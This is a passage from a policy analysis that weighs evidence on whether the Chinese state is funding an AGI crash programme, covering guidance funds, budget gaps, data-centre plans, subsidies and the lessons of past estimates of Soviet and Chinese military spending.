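Although state funds took stakes in several model developers during 2026, the view's supporters have not reconsidered it in print. Chan restated his position to Congress in April, and in June he discussed the two countries' differing strategies on a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still held in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

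This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sources overlap. Chan led the RAND paper and wrote the Brookings article, the essay on AGI and the testimony. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for the claim that people associated with the United States built the story of a race. Their own evidence is that China lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race and does not talk or behave in public like a competitor for superintelligence. Most of the works they cite for this date from 2025 or the spring of 2026. This evidence does not address who owns the developers.

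Chan's February essay is more useful because it lists the changes that would make him take notice: Beijing letting in American chips freely, taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, or pushing developers to stop publishing their models. State shareholdings are not on the list, so by his criteria a stake in a developer changes nothing. That seems too lenient, because a state could direct research through the developer's board without taking over any data centres, although a minority stake bought for profit would give it little say.

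The indicator on published models has since become less reassuring. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. The developers' leaders said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, and Xi Jinping again praised open-source AI. Restrictions would be the kind of change that Chan said would matter, though they could reflect worries about security or commercial secrets as easily as a race.

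No one in this camp claims that the policy is permanent. DiPippo and his co-authors see industrial policy moving from growth towards security, self-reliance and leadership at the technological frontier, and frontier leadership fits less well with the productivity aims that *Full Stack* described a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, as leaders' views of the country's technology and economic position changed. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk in Washington of a race could push Beijing into one.

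## The case that the accounts cannot settle it

Both camps above cite the national AI fund, the Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme and the Big Fund's third phase, and they mostly agree on the sums. They disagree about what a government with the other motive would have done. A third view is that the accounts cannot settle this, because the published figures are too incomplete and fit both explanations too well. This view draws more on the caveats of people who have tried to count Chinese research money, and on two older disputes over a rival's military spending, than on any one advocate.

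The gaps in the accounts are large. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a 2019 CSET paper by Acharya and Arnold, reports that China's finance ministry gave no line item for 308.8 billion of the 832.7 billion yuan of public spending on science and technology in 2018. Acharya and Arnold suspect that some of the unexplained money was military. The ministry sorted the research money it did itemise mainly by stage, from basic research to experimental development, with no heading for AI. American documents have a milder version of this problem, since they rarely separate research on an AI surveillance system from the cost of its equipment and staff. The budget is also only one of many policy instruments. DiPippo and colleagues count 18 in Chinese industrial policy, in five channels.

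If Beijing published every payment from the national AI fund, outsiders would know which companies got the money. But they still could not tell from a list of robot makers and small software firms whether Beijing was prioritizing AGI.

### How far one fund should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should count. It is the probability of the observation if a crash programme exists, divided by its probability if none exists:

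likelihood ratio = P(observation if there is a crash programme) ÷ P(observation if there is none)

A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, however large the sum. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the observation should change an analyst's mind. The analyst updates a belief by multiplying the old odds by the ratio. A probability of 10 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 9.

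Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a crash programme for AGI. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Observation | Probability if crash programme | Probability if none | Ratio | New estimate, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state sets up a 60 billion yuan AI fund | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | about 12% |
| Most of such a fund goes to one laboratory | 30% | 2% | 15 | about 63% |
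| No laboratory gets most of the fund | 70% | 98% | 0.7 | about 7% |

The new fund barely changes the estimate, because a government with an ordinary industrial policy would very likely set one up too. The fund's size hardly matters unless that size is much more likely under one policy than the other. Giving most of the money to one laboratory matters far more because, although the analyst thinks it fairly unlikely under a crash programme, it would be even less likely without one.

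The last row shows why the wide spread of Chinese AI money has not ended the argument. If a crash programme would often produce no visible concentration of funds, the absence of one is only mild evidence against such a programme.

Most of the dispute is about the numbers in the third column. Governments with no interest in AGI also back national champions, and state investors like to buy into companies that already look successful. If ordinary industrial policy would put most of a fund into one developer one time in ten, rather than one time in fifty, the ratio drops from 15 to 3 and the new estimate is 25 per cent. The ratios also depend on which hypothesis is being tested. The drive Johnson describes is not a crash programme and would spread money almost as widely as industrial policy does, so for that hypothesis nearly every observation about funds has a ratio close to 1.

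Adding up many weak signs does not easily solve this problem, because the signs are not independent. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to about 6.2 and raise the estimate from 10 to about 41 per cent. But the national AI fund and the Bank of China's programme both date from January 2025, and a single decision to support the sector could have produced both, along with much of the local money that followed. In that case, an analyst who counts each announcement separately is counting one decision several times.

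### How the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet spending

Better information about a rival's spending can also change the estimate a great deal without changing much else. During the Cold War, Moscow published a defence budget that Western analysts did not believe, so the CIA made its own estimate. Its analysts counted the missiles, tanks, ships and soldiers revealed by satellites and other intelligence sources, estimated what each would cost, and added these up to get a total in roubles, which they then compared with the size of the Soviet economy.

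In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8 per cent of gross national product (GNP) to 11–13 per cent. New information had shown that Soviet factories charged much more for weapons than the agency had assumed, so the same forces cost about twice as much as it had thought.

Some critics doubted that prices explained the whole error. William Colby, as CIA director, had told a congressional subcommittee that weapons purchases and military construction fell from about 40 per cent of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20 per cent in 1972. The revised estimate put that share at about 40 per cent for the years since 1970. The revision doubled both the estimated total and the weapons share, so the estimated cost of the weapons rose about fourfold. One critic argued at the time that so large a jump pointed to a more basic mistake, but even he was criticising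 the agency's costing and did not claim that analysts had found new missiles.

The CIA concluded from the new figure that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had believed. Opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, took the figure as proof of how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice for military power. Both readings were reasonable, and the accounts were not enough to choose between them or to establish what Soviet leaders wanted.

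Estimates of Soviet defence spending also changed over time. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, which covers 1967 to 1977, put it at an almost constant 11–12 per cent of GNP, or 12–13 per cent on a broader definition of defence. By 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the share had risen from 12–14 per cent in the early 1970s to 15–17 per cent in the early 1980s. They had also concluded that a slowdown in spending began in 1974, two years earlier than they had thought. Their report did not explain the slowdown. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had suggested the year before that Soviet leaders may have regarded the outside threat as manageable, but this was a guess about their motives, made some ten years after the slowdown began.

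Export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and domestic substitutes may cost more for the same computing power. A rise in the yuan spent on AI could therefore mean a bigger effort or just higher prices.

### The dispute over China's military budget

In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Beaver (2024) argues that today's debates over Chinese military spending closely resemble those over Soviet spending. He concludes that Washington should again train economists to make such estimates, so he, at least, thinks better ones are possible.

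Current estimates of China's military spending are far apart. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* gives an official budget of about $246.5 billion for 2025. For the same year, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates $335.5 billion and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) $341 billion. The Pentagon said in 2025 that real spending may be 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, estimated $711 billion for 2022, as Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* reports. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) gives $471 billion for 2024. Since the estimates cover different years, the last column below is the fairest comparison.

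| Estimate | Year | Amount | Multiple of that year's official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2024 | $232 billion | 1 |
| Pentagon | stated in 2025 | 32 to 63 per cent above official | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $335.5 billion | 1.4 |
| IISS | 2025 | $341 billion | 1.4 |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | 2.0 |
| AEI | 2022 | $711 billion | about 3 |

Part of the gap comes from items outside the official budget. CSIS lists some military research, parts of the space programme, the running costs of provincial bases and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Fravel and colleagues calculate that adding the missing items raises the 2024 total from $232 billion to $333 billion at market exchange rates. The official budget also covers things that many countries fund outside their defence budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

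The rest of the rise, from $333 billion to $471 billion, comes from the conversion into dollars. Many goods are cheaper and wages are lower in China, so a yuan buys more there than the exchange rate implies. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate based on what the same goods cost in each country. In the World Bank's 2017 price survey, the PPP rate was 4.2 yuan to the dollar for the economy as a whole and 9.3 for machinery and equipment, when the market rate was about 6.8. So 100 billion yuan of equipment is worth about $24 billion at the economy-wide rate, $11 billion at the machinery rate and $15 billion at the market rate. Machinery cost China more than the exchange rate implied, partly because it imported so much of it.

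Fravel and colleagues blame the highest estimates on misuse of these rates. Some studies apply the economy-wide rate to the whole budget, even to fighter jets. A well-known 2019 study by Peter Robertson used a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labour, which makes Chinese soldiers look extremely cheap. Fravel and colleagues compared actual pay. An American sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month and the Chinese equivalent about 7,300 yuan, which implies a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar.

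They also found that some analysts add hidden items to China's budget but leave the same items out of America's. When they added veterans' benefits, the Coast Guard and possibly other items to the Pentagon's budget, American spending came to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, and Chinese spending was equal to 36 to 38 per cent of it. Comparing the two official budgets gives 28 per cent, and dividing a $700 billion estimate of Chinese spending by the Pentagon's main budget gives 85 per cent, though all three calculations look respectable.

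Both errors are easy to make with AI. Advanced chips trade at world prices, so a PPP rate that suits engineers' salaries would overstate a budget made up largely of chips. Fravel and colleagues also name AI among the fields where a domestic equivalent may cost China more than the foreign original. Acharya and Arnold point out that Chinese guidance funds resemble private venture capital more than research grants, so an analyst who counts them has to count American venture capital too. They expect that comparison to favour the United States.

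### Who can still read the registers

Much of the evidence that would have a high likelihood ratio is in company records, which list who owns a developer and who controls its owners. Foreign access to these records has shrunk since China's new data laws began taking effect in 2021. Rules on sending data abroad came into full force in September 2022, and in March 2023 the internet regulator suspended some foreign access to CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that foreign users lost access to theses, conference papers, the national census and the statistical yearbooks.

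Company data also became harder to reach from abroad at about the same time. By May 2023 users outside the mainland could no longer reach the company database Tianyancha or its rival Qichacha, according to Bloomberg (2023). *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Reuters, 2023) cites sources who said that Wind, the leading financial database, had cut offshore users off from companies' shareholding structures and ultimate controllers, and from figures on home and land sales in some cities. Land sales help to pay for local funds. Foreign firms that do such research inside China also came under pressure. Taipei Times (2023) reported in May that Beijing had recently targeted the local offices of Bain, Mintz Group and Capvision, and that a counter-espionage law passed in April had widened the range of activities that could count as spying.

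Tenders, the public notices through which the state buys things, are the other detailed source. CSET researchers studying the Chinese military's use of AI could still read more than 18,300 contracts that the armed forces had published, the South China Morning Post reported. The extent of later restrictions on these records is less well documented than the loss of the company databases.

Foreign users kept some access to Chinese company data. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg that they could still get Wind's other data. Qichacha later passed a security review and announced an overseas version with the same types of data, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) described brokers who had begun selling data that foreigners could no longer look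 up. Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a guide for investigators, lists one private company database that sells overseas subscriptions, but also a market regulator's site that requires a Chinese identity card number and blocks foreign VPNs. People inside China can see more, and a year after the closures Reuters could still cite Tianyancha on the Big Fund's third phase.

The restrictions have hidden some kinds of evidence more than others. Ministries still announce new funds with large headline numbers, which are the observations with ratios near 1. Ownership records, which could show a state fund taking control of a laboratory, have become harder to get. This also makes it less informative to find no sign of a crash programme. With the invented numbers, if outsiders would notice only half of the cases in which one laboratory got most of a fund, seeing no such case should lower the analyst's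 estimate from 10 per cent to about 9, not to 7. The estimate should fall even less if a government with a crash programme took more trouble to hide the money.

### What partial figures can rule out

Some estimates can be rejected even when the exact figure is uncertain. Fravel and colleagues tested the $700 billion claim against things that are hard to hide. China has fewer modern fighter aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than a country spending that much should have, and it still imports aircraft engines. They conclude that no reasonable method puts China on the verge of matching American spending, though they don't claim that their own figure of $471 billion is exact.

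Acharya and Arnold did something similar for AI research. In 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, had estimated that total spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often repeated this as if it were government research money. To test such claims, Acharya and Arnold took the finance ministry's totals and used two programmes that published project descriptions to estimate the share that went to AI. For applied research they read 594 planned projects in the National Key R&D Programs, a central grant scheme. They counted 22 as AI under a strict definition and 85, almost four times as many, under a generous one that included robots and "smart" infrastructure.

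Even so, AI received only about 13 per cent of the money in those calls under the generous definition. The final estimate for all government AI research in 2018, with a rough allowance for the military, was $2 billion to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in these figures but moderate to high confidence that the state was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research. The ministry's itemised research spending supports the second judgment. It came to about $63 billion, so $20 billion for AI would have been nearly a third of it.

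The same reasoning applies to patterns of spending. The national venture capital guidance fund cannot secretly bankroll a single giant laboratory unless its managers break the rules that spread its money over many young companies.

The main limit of bounds like these is their age. Acharya and Arnold's bound covers research spending in 2018, years before the Bank of China's programme and the national AI fund. It leaves out bank loans and the chips that state companies have to buy. Repeating the work for 2026 would be harder. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, concluded that the grant programmes that outsiders could examine closely made up only about 10 per cent of the roughly $60 billion China spent on non-defence research in 2018. They thought it unlikely that anyone could study the other 90 per cent in the same detail.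 Conservative Daily News (2020), which reported this, described the whole $60 billion as AI research, but the sentence it quoted from the institute was about research of every kind.

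## How much the Chinese state spends on AI

Commentators' figures for Chinese state spending on AI run from about $2 billion in a single year to more than $1 trillion, mainly because they count different things. The smallest covers government research in 2018, while the largest is the capital that investors have promised to all guidance funds, which finance every kind of industry and often industrial parks. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) warned in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* that Chinese governments had announced large sums for AI, but that it was unclear how much they had spent, who supplied the money and who received it. Most figures published since leave the same questions open.

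The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, estimates guidance fund investment in AI firms at $184 billion. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast for 2025. In June 2026 several outlets described a plan for state-financed data centres, including MForum.ru in *Китай готов вложить в ИИ еще $295 млрд в ближайшие 5 лет* ("China is ready to invest another $295 billion in AI over the next 5 years", 2026).

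| Source | What the figure counts | Stage of the money | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold, 2019 | Government AI research in 2018 | Spent, by inference from budget totals | $2.0–8.4 billion |
| Acharya and Arnold, 2019 | Guidance fund investment in AI business in 2018 | Invested, on generous assumptions | $2–8 billion |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | Guidance fund investment in AI firms, 2000–2023 | Invested | $184 billion |
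| Bank of America, 2025, in Tech Wire Asia | Capital expenditure on AI in 2025, by government and companies | Forecast | $84–98 billion, up to $56 billion of it from government |
| Wang, 2026 | Guidance funds for all sectors, to the end of 2024 | Committed | 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) |
| Finance ministry, 2026 | Central science and technology budget, all fields | Budgeted | 426.42 billion yuan (about $61 billion) |
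| MForum.ru, 2026 | State-financed data centres over five years | Reported plan | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) |

### Finding AI in a budget with no AI heading

Acharya and Arnold's estimate of research spending is old, but its method shows how many assumptions it takes to derive a figure for AI from the Chinese budget. The calculation has four steps.

1. The ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan of basic research. Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation as a stand-in for all of it. A keyword search of a grants database found 1,268 AI-related grants from the foundation, worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of its grants there. The foundation's own figures for its main programme gave 1.2 per cent for AI, or 3.2 per cent with automation. One to three per cent of the total is 0.65 to 2 billion yuan.
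2. Applied research and experimental development came to 371.8 billion yuan. For AI's share they used the National Key R&D Programs. The funding calls did not give a budget for each project, so they assumed that all projects within a programme received equal amounts. AI's share was then 3 per cent under their strict definition and 13 per cent under the generous one. They lowered the second figure to 10 per cent, partly because much of that money probably paid for hardware such as robots. The result was 11 to 37 billion yuan.
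3. For military research they started from the 308.8 billion yuan that the ministry left unexplained. If all of it was military and 60 per cent went on research, a proportion they took from a study of 2011 spending, the armed forces had about 185 billion yuan for research. They assumed that AI received 1 to 10 per cent, which gives 1.8 to 19 billion yuan.
4. The three parts add up to between 13.5 and 57.5 billion yuan.

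Most of the total comes from applied research and development. The estimate for that category uses 40 funding calls worth 13.6 billion yuan to represent a budget 27 times as large. The figures are intended to show only the order of magnitude.

Acharya and Arnold's range equals 1.6 to 6.9 per cent of all government spending on science and technology in 2018. If those shares applied to the nearly 1.3 trillion yuan that the finance minister announced for 2026, AI would receive 21 to 90 billion yuan, or $3 billion to $13 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar. AI's share may well have grown since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although Recorded Future found signs that central spending on AI research was still falling until about 2023. If the share has doubled, the upper figure is 180 billion yuan, about $26 billion. Acharya and Arnold could rule out spending of tens of billions of dollars a year for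 2018, but that conclusion may not hold for 2026.

The central science budget for 2026 sets a firmer limit on the growth of AI grants. It rose by 10 per cent, or about 39 billion yuan ($5.5 billion). Beijing could not have increased its AI grants by more than that this year without cutting other sciences or using money from outside this budget.

Three unrelated Chinese figures are close to 1.2 trillion yuan and easy to confuse. The first is the government's 2025 science and technology budget, which China Banking News puts at 1.24 trillion, up 95.9 billion from the year before. The second is the central bank's relending programme for technology. The third is the size of China's AI industry, which Wei Wei of the industry ministry put at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. This last figure does not measure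 state spending on the industry.

### From fund targets to investments

Guidance funds have the largest headline figures and the widest gap between announcements and cash. Excluding infrastructure partnerships, Wang counts targets of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion. The gap of 3.95 trillion is more than three times the government's entire science and technology budget for 2025. Just 155 infrastructure partnerships account for the other 1.26 trillion of the 7.7 trillion in total commitments.

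DiPippo and colleagues give a much larger figure, more than 13 trillion yuan of commitments by 2025, and say the funds had invested roughly half of it. That would be about 6.5 trillion yuan, slightly more than the total promised to Wang's funds. The two counts may cover different funds, but the 13 trillion looks more like a target than a commitment, since adding the infrastructure partnerships to Wang's 10.39 trillion target would bring it closer to 13 trillion. Wang's lower figure for commitments is therefore safer to use.

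Many funds never reach their targets. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 funds by Yifan Wei, Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia, who found that only 26 per cent had reached their planned size by 2021. Only about a third had made any investments. Local governments had promised money they expected to raise from land sales, but those revenues collapsed with the property market.

Acharya and Arnold estimated how much guidance funds invested in AI in 2018, starting with 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology and had combined targets of $628 billion. Public reports suggested that guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would give these 48 at most $209 billion. The Big Fund, which invested unusually fast, had been investing about 20 per cent of its capital each year. At that pace the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion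 in 2018. Most of them covered many technologies besides AI, so they assumed that AI received about twice the share it had in the research programmes. This gave an estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for AI, or about 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of the $628 billion target, and they suspected that the real figure was lower still.

Stanford HAI's $184 billion is money the funds have invested, so it is more useful than any total of targets or commitments. Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2000 to 2023, it averages $7.7 billion a year. But guidance funds were rare until the mid-2010s. DiPippo and colleagues count fewer than 100 in 2014 and more than 2,100 in 2024. If the funds made all the investments from 2014 to 2023, the average is about $18 billion a year. The total may also include money from the funds' outside investors. A National Bureau of Economic Research study that tracks the same kind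 of investment defines AI firms broadly.

The $184 billion is about nine times the $20.4 billion that Stanford HAI reports for American public investment in AI between 2013 and 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The American figure covers contracts and grants, while the Chinese one covers shares that funds bought and may later sell.

### Counting the same yuan twice

Adding up the sizes of Chinese state funds can count the same money more than once, as with the national AI fund. The Big Fund's third phase contributed all but 60 million yuan of the AI fund's registered capital, though Wang describes the AI fund as only "partially carved out" of the third phase.

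The error grows when the AI fund invests through sub-funds. In a hypothetical sub-fund of 10 billion yuan, the AI fund supplies 3 billion and other investors supply the rest.

| Fund | Headline size (billion yuan) | Received from the fund above | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 | 0 | 344 |
| National AI fund | 60.06 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Invented sub-fund | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 414.06 | 63 | 351.06 |

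Adding the funds' headline sizes gives 414 billion yuan, about 18 per cent too much. Even the 7 billion yuan of new money may be counted twice if some of it comes from a Shanghai city fund that is listed separately. The six state-owned banks hold a third of the Big Fund's third phase, so they provide about 1 billion of the 3 billion yuan that reaches the sub-fund. A separate count of bank support for technology could include that 1 billion again. The finance ministry provides only about half a billion of the 3 billion.

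The same money can be counted yet again when it reaches a company. In May 2026 the AI fund was planning to lead a funding round that might bring DeepSeek 3 to 4 billion yuan, according to Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026). A tally of start-up funding would include the whole round, even though the AI fund's share was already counted in the 344 billion. To avoid double counting, an analyst can count the money either when it enters the first fund or when the last fund invests it in a company, but not both.

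Local announcements may also overlap. Zhang lists a planned 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics in Shenzhen and more than 23 billion yuan that Guangdong province has committed through various funds. Shenzhen is in Guangdong, so the larger sum may include the smaller. He also lists a 100 billion yuan fund in Beijing, which would supply under 7 billion yuan a year on average over its 15 years. This fund is separate from the city's hope of building an embodied AI industry worth 100 billion yuan.

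A local fund can start with much less money than its announced size. Guangzhou's AI fund is supposed to reach 20 billion yuan, but Macao News reports that its initial phase consists of three sub-funds of 0.5 to 3 billion each, or 9 billion at most. If the 40 per cent limit on city and district money applies to each sub-fund, Guangzhou's governments will pay no more than 3.6 billion yuan in this phase. The city's state-owned companies also oversee nearly 200 older funds, worth more than 160 billion yuan in total, with AI as a stated main investment area. These funds have invested in chip companies such as Cambricon and CanSemi, some of which may also have money from national funds.

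### Data centres

The main estimate of state spending on AI infrastructure is Bank of America's forecast, which put Chinese capital expenditure on AI at 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, up to 48 per cent more than in 2024. The upper figure soon became the one people quoted. Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025) gave the full range in its text but only the upper figure in its headline, and The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* mentioned only the 700 billion.

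According to Tech Wire Asia, the bank expected up to 400 billion yuan to come from government and 172 billion from internet companies, with the rest from telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds. That leaves 128 billion at the top of the range. The main telecoms operators are state-owned and local governments issue the bonds, so state-linked money could make up three-quarters of the total.

The government's 400 billion yuan deserves some caution. It is more than twice the cash subsidies that listed Chinese companies outside finance reported for 2025, so it must include much besides subsidies, but Tech Wire Asia does not break it down. Bank of America's forecast also left no more than 300 billion yuan for the big technology companies, the telecoms operators and the bonds together, while the Renmin University researchers expected those companies alone to invest 490 billion. If the researchers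 were right, either Bank of America's total was too low or the government's part of it was too high.

The data-centre plan reported in 2026 would cost 2 trillion yuan over five years, or about 400 billion a year if spent evenly. MForum.ru reports that the state would borrow much of the money, partly through special government bonds with terms of more than ten years, and that private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would invest separately. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Exame, citing Bloomberg, reports that at least 80 per cent of the components, including AI chips, would have to come from Chinese suppliers.

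This plan is fair evidence for the national-drive view, because it would put central borrowing behind computing power on a far larger scale than China's AI funds. But the centres would also serve quantum computing and humanoid robots, and the government's wish to find customers for Huawei could explain the rule on components. A single giant cluster for one laboratory would be much stronger evidence than a national network run by state telecoms operators. The plan may also replace some of the spending in Bank of America's forecast, so adding the two sums of 400 billion could overstate the total.

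### Subsidies, tax breaks and mandates

While the announced sums have grown, some older kinds of support have shrunk. DiPippo and colleagues added up the government subsidies in the accounts of 5,377 non-financial companies on China's stock markets. The total rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to a peak of about 240 billion in 2022, then fell to about 182 billion in 2025. As a share of the companies' revenue, subsidies peaked in 2020 at about 0.46 per cent and fell to 0.29 per cent by 2025.

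Tax breaks followed a similar path, nearly tripling between 2013 and 2022 to about 367 billion yuan, then slipping to about 308 billion in 2025. These estimates are the difference between the tax each company paid and what it would have owed at the standard 25 per cent rate. A company that pays 150 million yuan on a profit of 1 billion, instead of 250 million, has received a tax break of 100 million. If its profit halves and its tax rate stays the same, the tax break halves too, even though the government has changed nothing. The paper attributes part of the decline to weaker profits, so the fall in cash subsidies is better evidence of a change in policy.

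The government has also made research cheaper through the tax system. Since 2023, every qualifying company has been able to deduct twice its research spending from its taxable profit. DiPippo and colleagues cite OECD estimates that, for large, profitable firms, this relief is worth more than 32 per cent of research costs, compared with 3 per cent in the United States. The relief helps Alibaba or Tencent immediately, but a young developer that loses money gains little until it makes a profit.

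These figures cover all industries but exclude unlisted AI companies. They suggest that Beijing has not protected the whole technology sector from tighter budgets. In 2024 subsidies fell most for industrial and information technology companies, although chip and software makers still received large amounts relative to their profits. In March 2026 the State Council said it would draw up a list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. Falling subsidies for technology companies are mild evidence against an all-out AGI effort, but the figures would not include generous support for two or three unlisted laboratories.

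The mandates that DiPippo and colleagues see replacing some of this spending already cover much public purchasing. Government offices, for instance, must buy domestic computers, operating systems and databases that meet the state's security standards. State-owned companies are under pressure to try newly developed Chinese equipment, and the central government pays most of the premium for insurance against its failure.

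A rule from September 2025 gives Chinese-made goods a 20 per cent price advantage in bids for government contracts. If a foreign server costs 100,000 yuan and a Chinese one 118,000, officials treat the Chinese bid as 94,400 and choose it. The buyer then pays 18,000 yuan more than the foreign server would have cost, and the extra spending isn't recorded as a subsidy.

If the data-centre plan goes ahead, its 80 per cent rule will have the same effect on a far larger scale. China Mobile and China Telecom will bear the extra cost wherever Chinese chips are more expensive or slower than imported ones. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether mandates are more efficient than subsidies or just accumulate unfunded obligations.

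### A defensible range

*Red Ink*, a 2022 CSIS report by DiPippo, Ilaria Mazzocco and Scott Kennedy, estimated that China spent at least 1.7 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on industrial policy of all kinds in 2019, compared with 0.39 per cent in the United States. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated about 4 per cent for China in 2023. Applied to China's 2025 GDP, those rates come to roughly 2.3 trillion and 5.5 trillion yuan.

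The IMF estimate is higher mainly because it puts a market value on cheap credit and land, and assumes that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones. DiPippo and colleagues cite evidence that listed companies, which produced only about 9 per cent of China's output in 2023, received 30 to 50 per cent of all industrial subsidies in an earlier period. If so, the IMF's assumption overstates the total. DiPippo is defending his own lower estimate, but the objection is sound.

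The most defensible estimate for AI alone adds research spending to investment by the guidance funds. Research comes to 21 billion yuan a year if AI's share of science spending has stayed at the bottom of Acharya and Arnold's range, or 180 billion if it has doubled from the top. Stanford's total for the guidance funds adds 54 to 129 billion a year, depending on how many years the investments cover. Together, these come to about 75 to 310 billion yuan ($11 billion to $44 billion) a year. That is roughly 3 to 13 per cent of Chinese industrial policy spending at the CSIS rate, so AI could be either one favoured technology among many or one of the state's largest commitments.

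Adding all 400 billion yuan of government spending in Bank of America's estimate would raise the upper limit to about 710 billion yuan, or $100 billion. The true total is very likely lower, because 400 billion was the most the bank expected and some of that money probably passes through funds already counted.

State support could double within even the narrower range without outsiders noticing. The fund figure may be too high because it includes outside investors' money and a broad set of companies, or too low because it stops in 2023, before the national AI fund existed. The range also leaves out tax relief, the state's purchases of AI, cheap bank credit, most of the money for chip factories, and the extra cost of domestic chips and servers. Nobody has published an economy-wide estimate of that extra cost.

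## Whether the money is concentrated on a few laboratories

A total of 75 to 310 billion yuan a year could keep one or two laboratories at the frontier or give modest sums to thousands of firms, and only the list of recipients shows which. Until 2023 that list was very long. In 2026 state investors also bought shares in some of China's leading model developers, so the argument now depends on how much they invested and what they got in return.

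### Thousands of recipients before 2023

Chinese government venture funds put 73 per cent of their money into other funds, so their direct investments reveal little about which companies end up with it. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) matches the names of 1,863 state funds against shareholder records in Tianyancha and traces each stake through up to four layers of ownership, stopping at companies that make or sell something. This links the state funds to 45,419 companies through 6,514 intermediate funds and covers more than 90 per cent of the money.

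The funds had $912 billion by mid-2023, and 23 per cent of what they invested went to AI firms. The study puts that share at $184 billion, the same figure Stanford HAI later published. However, 23 per cent of $912 billion is $210 billion. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 23 per cent applies only to money the researchers could trace to a company, which would be about $800 billion.

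An "AI firm" here is any company whose registered business description contains one of a list of keywords, which includes machine learning and neural networks but also big data, robotics and automation. About 1.4 million of the 80 million companies in the database matched, and some of them may never have built an AI product. Only 9,623 of the matching companies, fewer than one in a hundred, received any of the state's AI money, at an average of about $19 million each. SCCEI's summary of the study wrongly says the money went to all 1.4 million. The average is reasonable funding for a young software company but trivial for training frontier models, though it could hide a few very large stakes.

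State funds hardly favoured AI more than private funds did. Private funds put 21 per cent of their money into the same set of AI firms, two percentage points less than state funds, and four of the five industries that received the most money were the same for both. The gap should have been wider if Beijing had been using the state funds for an AGI drive before 2023.

The funds' locations also fit broad industrial policy. Private funds were mostly based in the rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces had almost none. State funds were spread roughly in line with AI firms, with somewhat more than their share in poor provinces, where local governments' own funds supplied a larger part of the money. State funds also backed weaker companies, which had produced about a third as much software by the time of investment as those chosen by private funds. The state-backed firms then grew faster,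 raising their software output by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, though from a lower base. Provincial officials who want local growth would invest this way, unlike a ministry looking for the laboratory most likely to build AGI.

The study's deal records come largely from public disclosures and the funds' own reports, which Beraja and colleagues say may over-represent large, late and successful deals. Its data also stop in 2023.

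### The stakes of 2026

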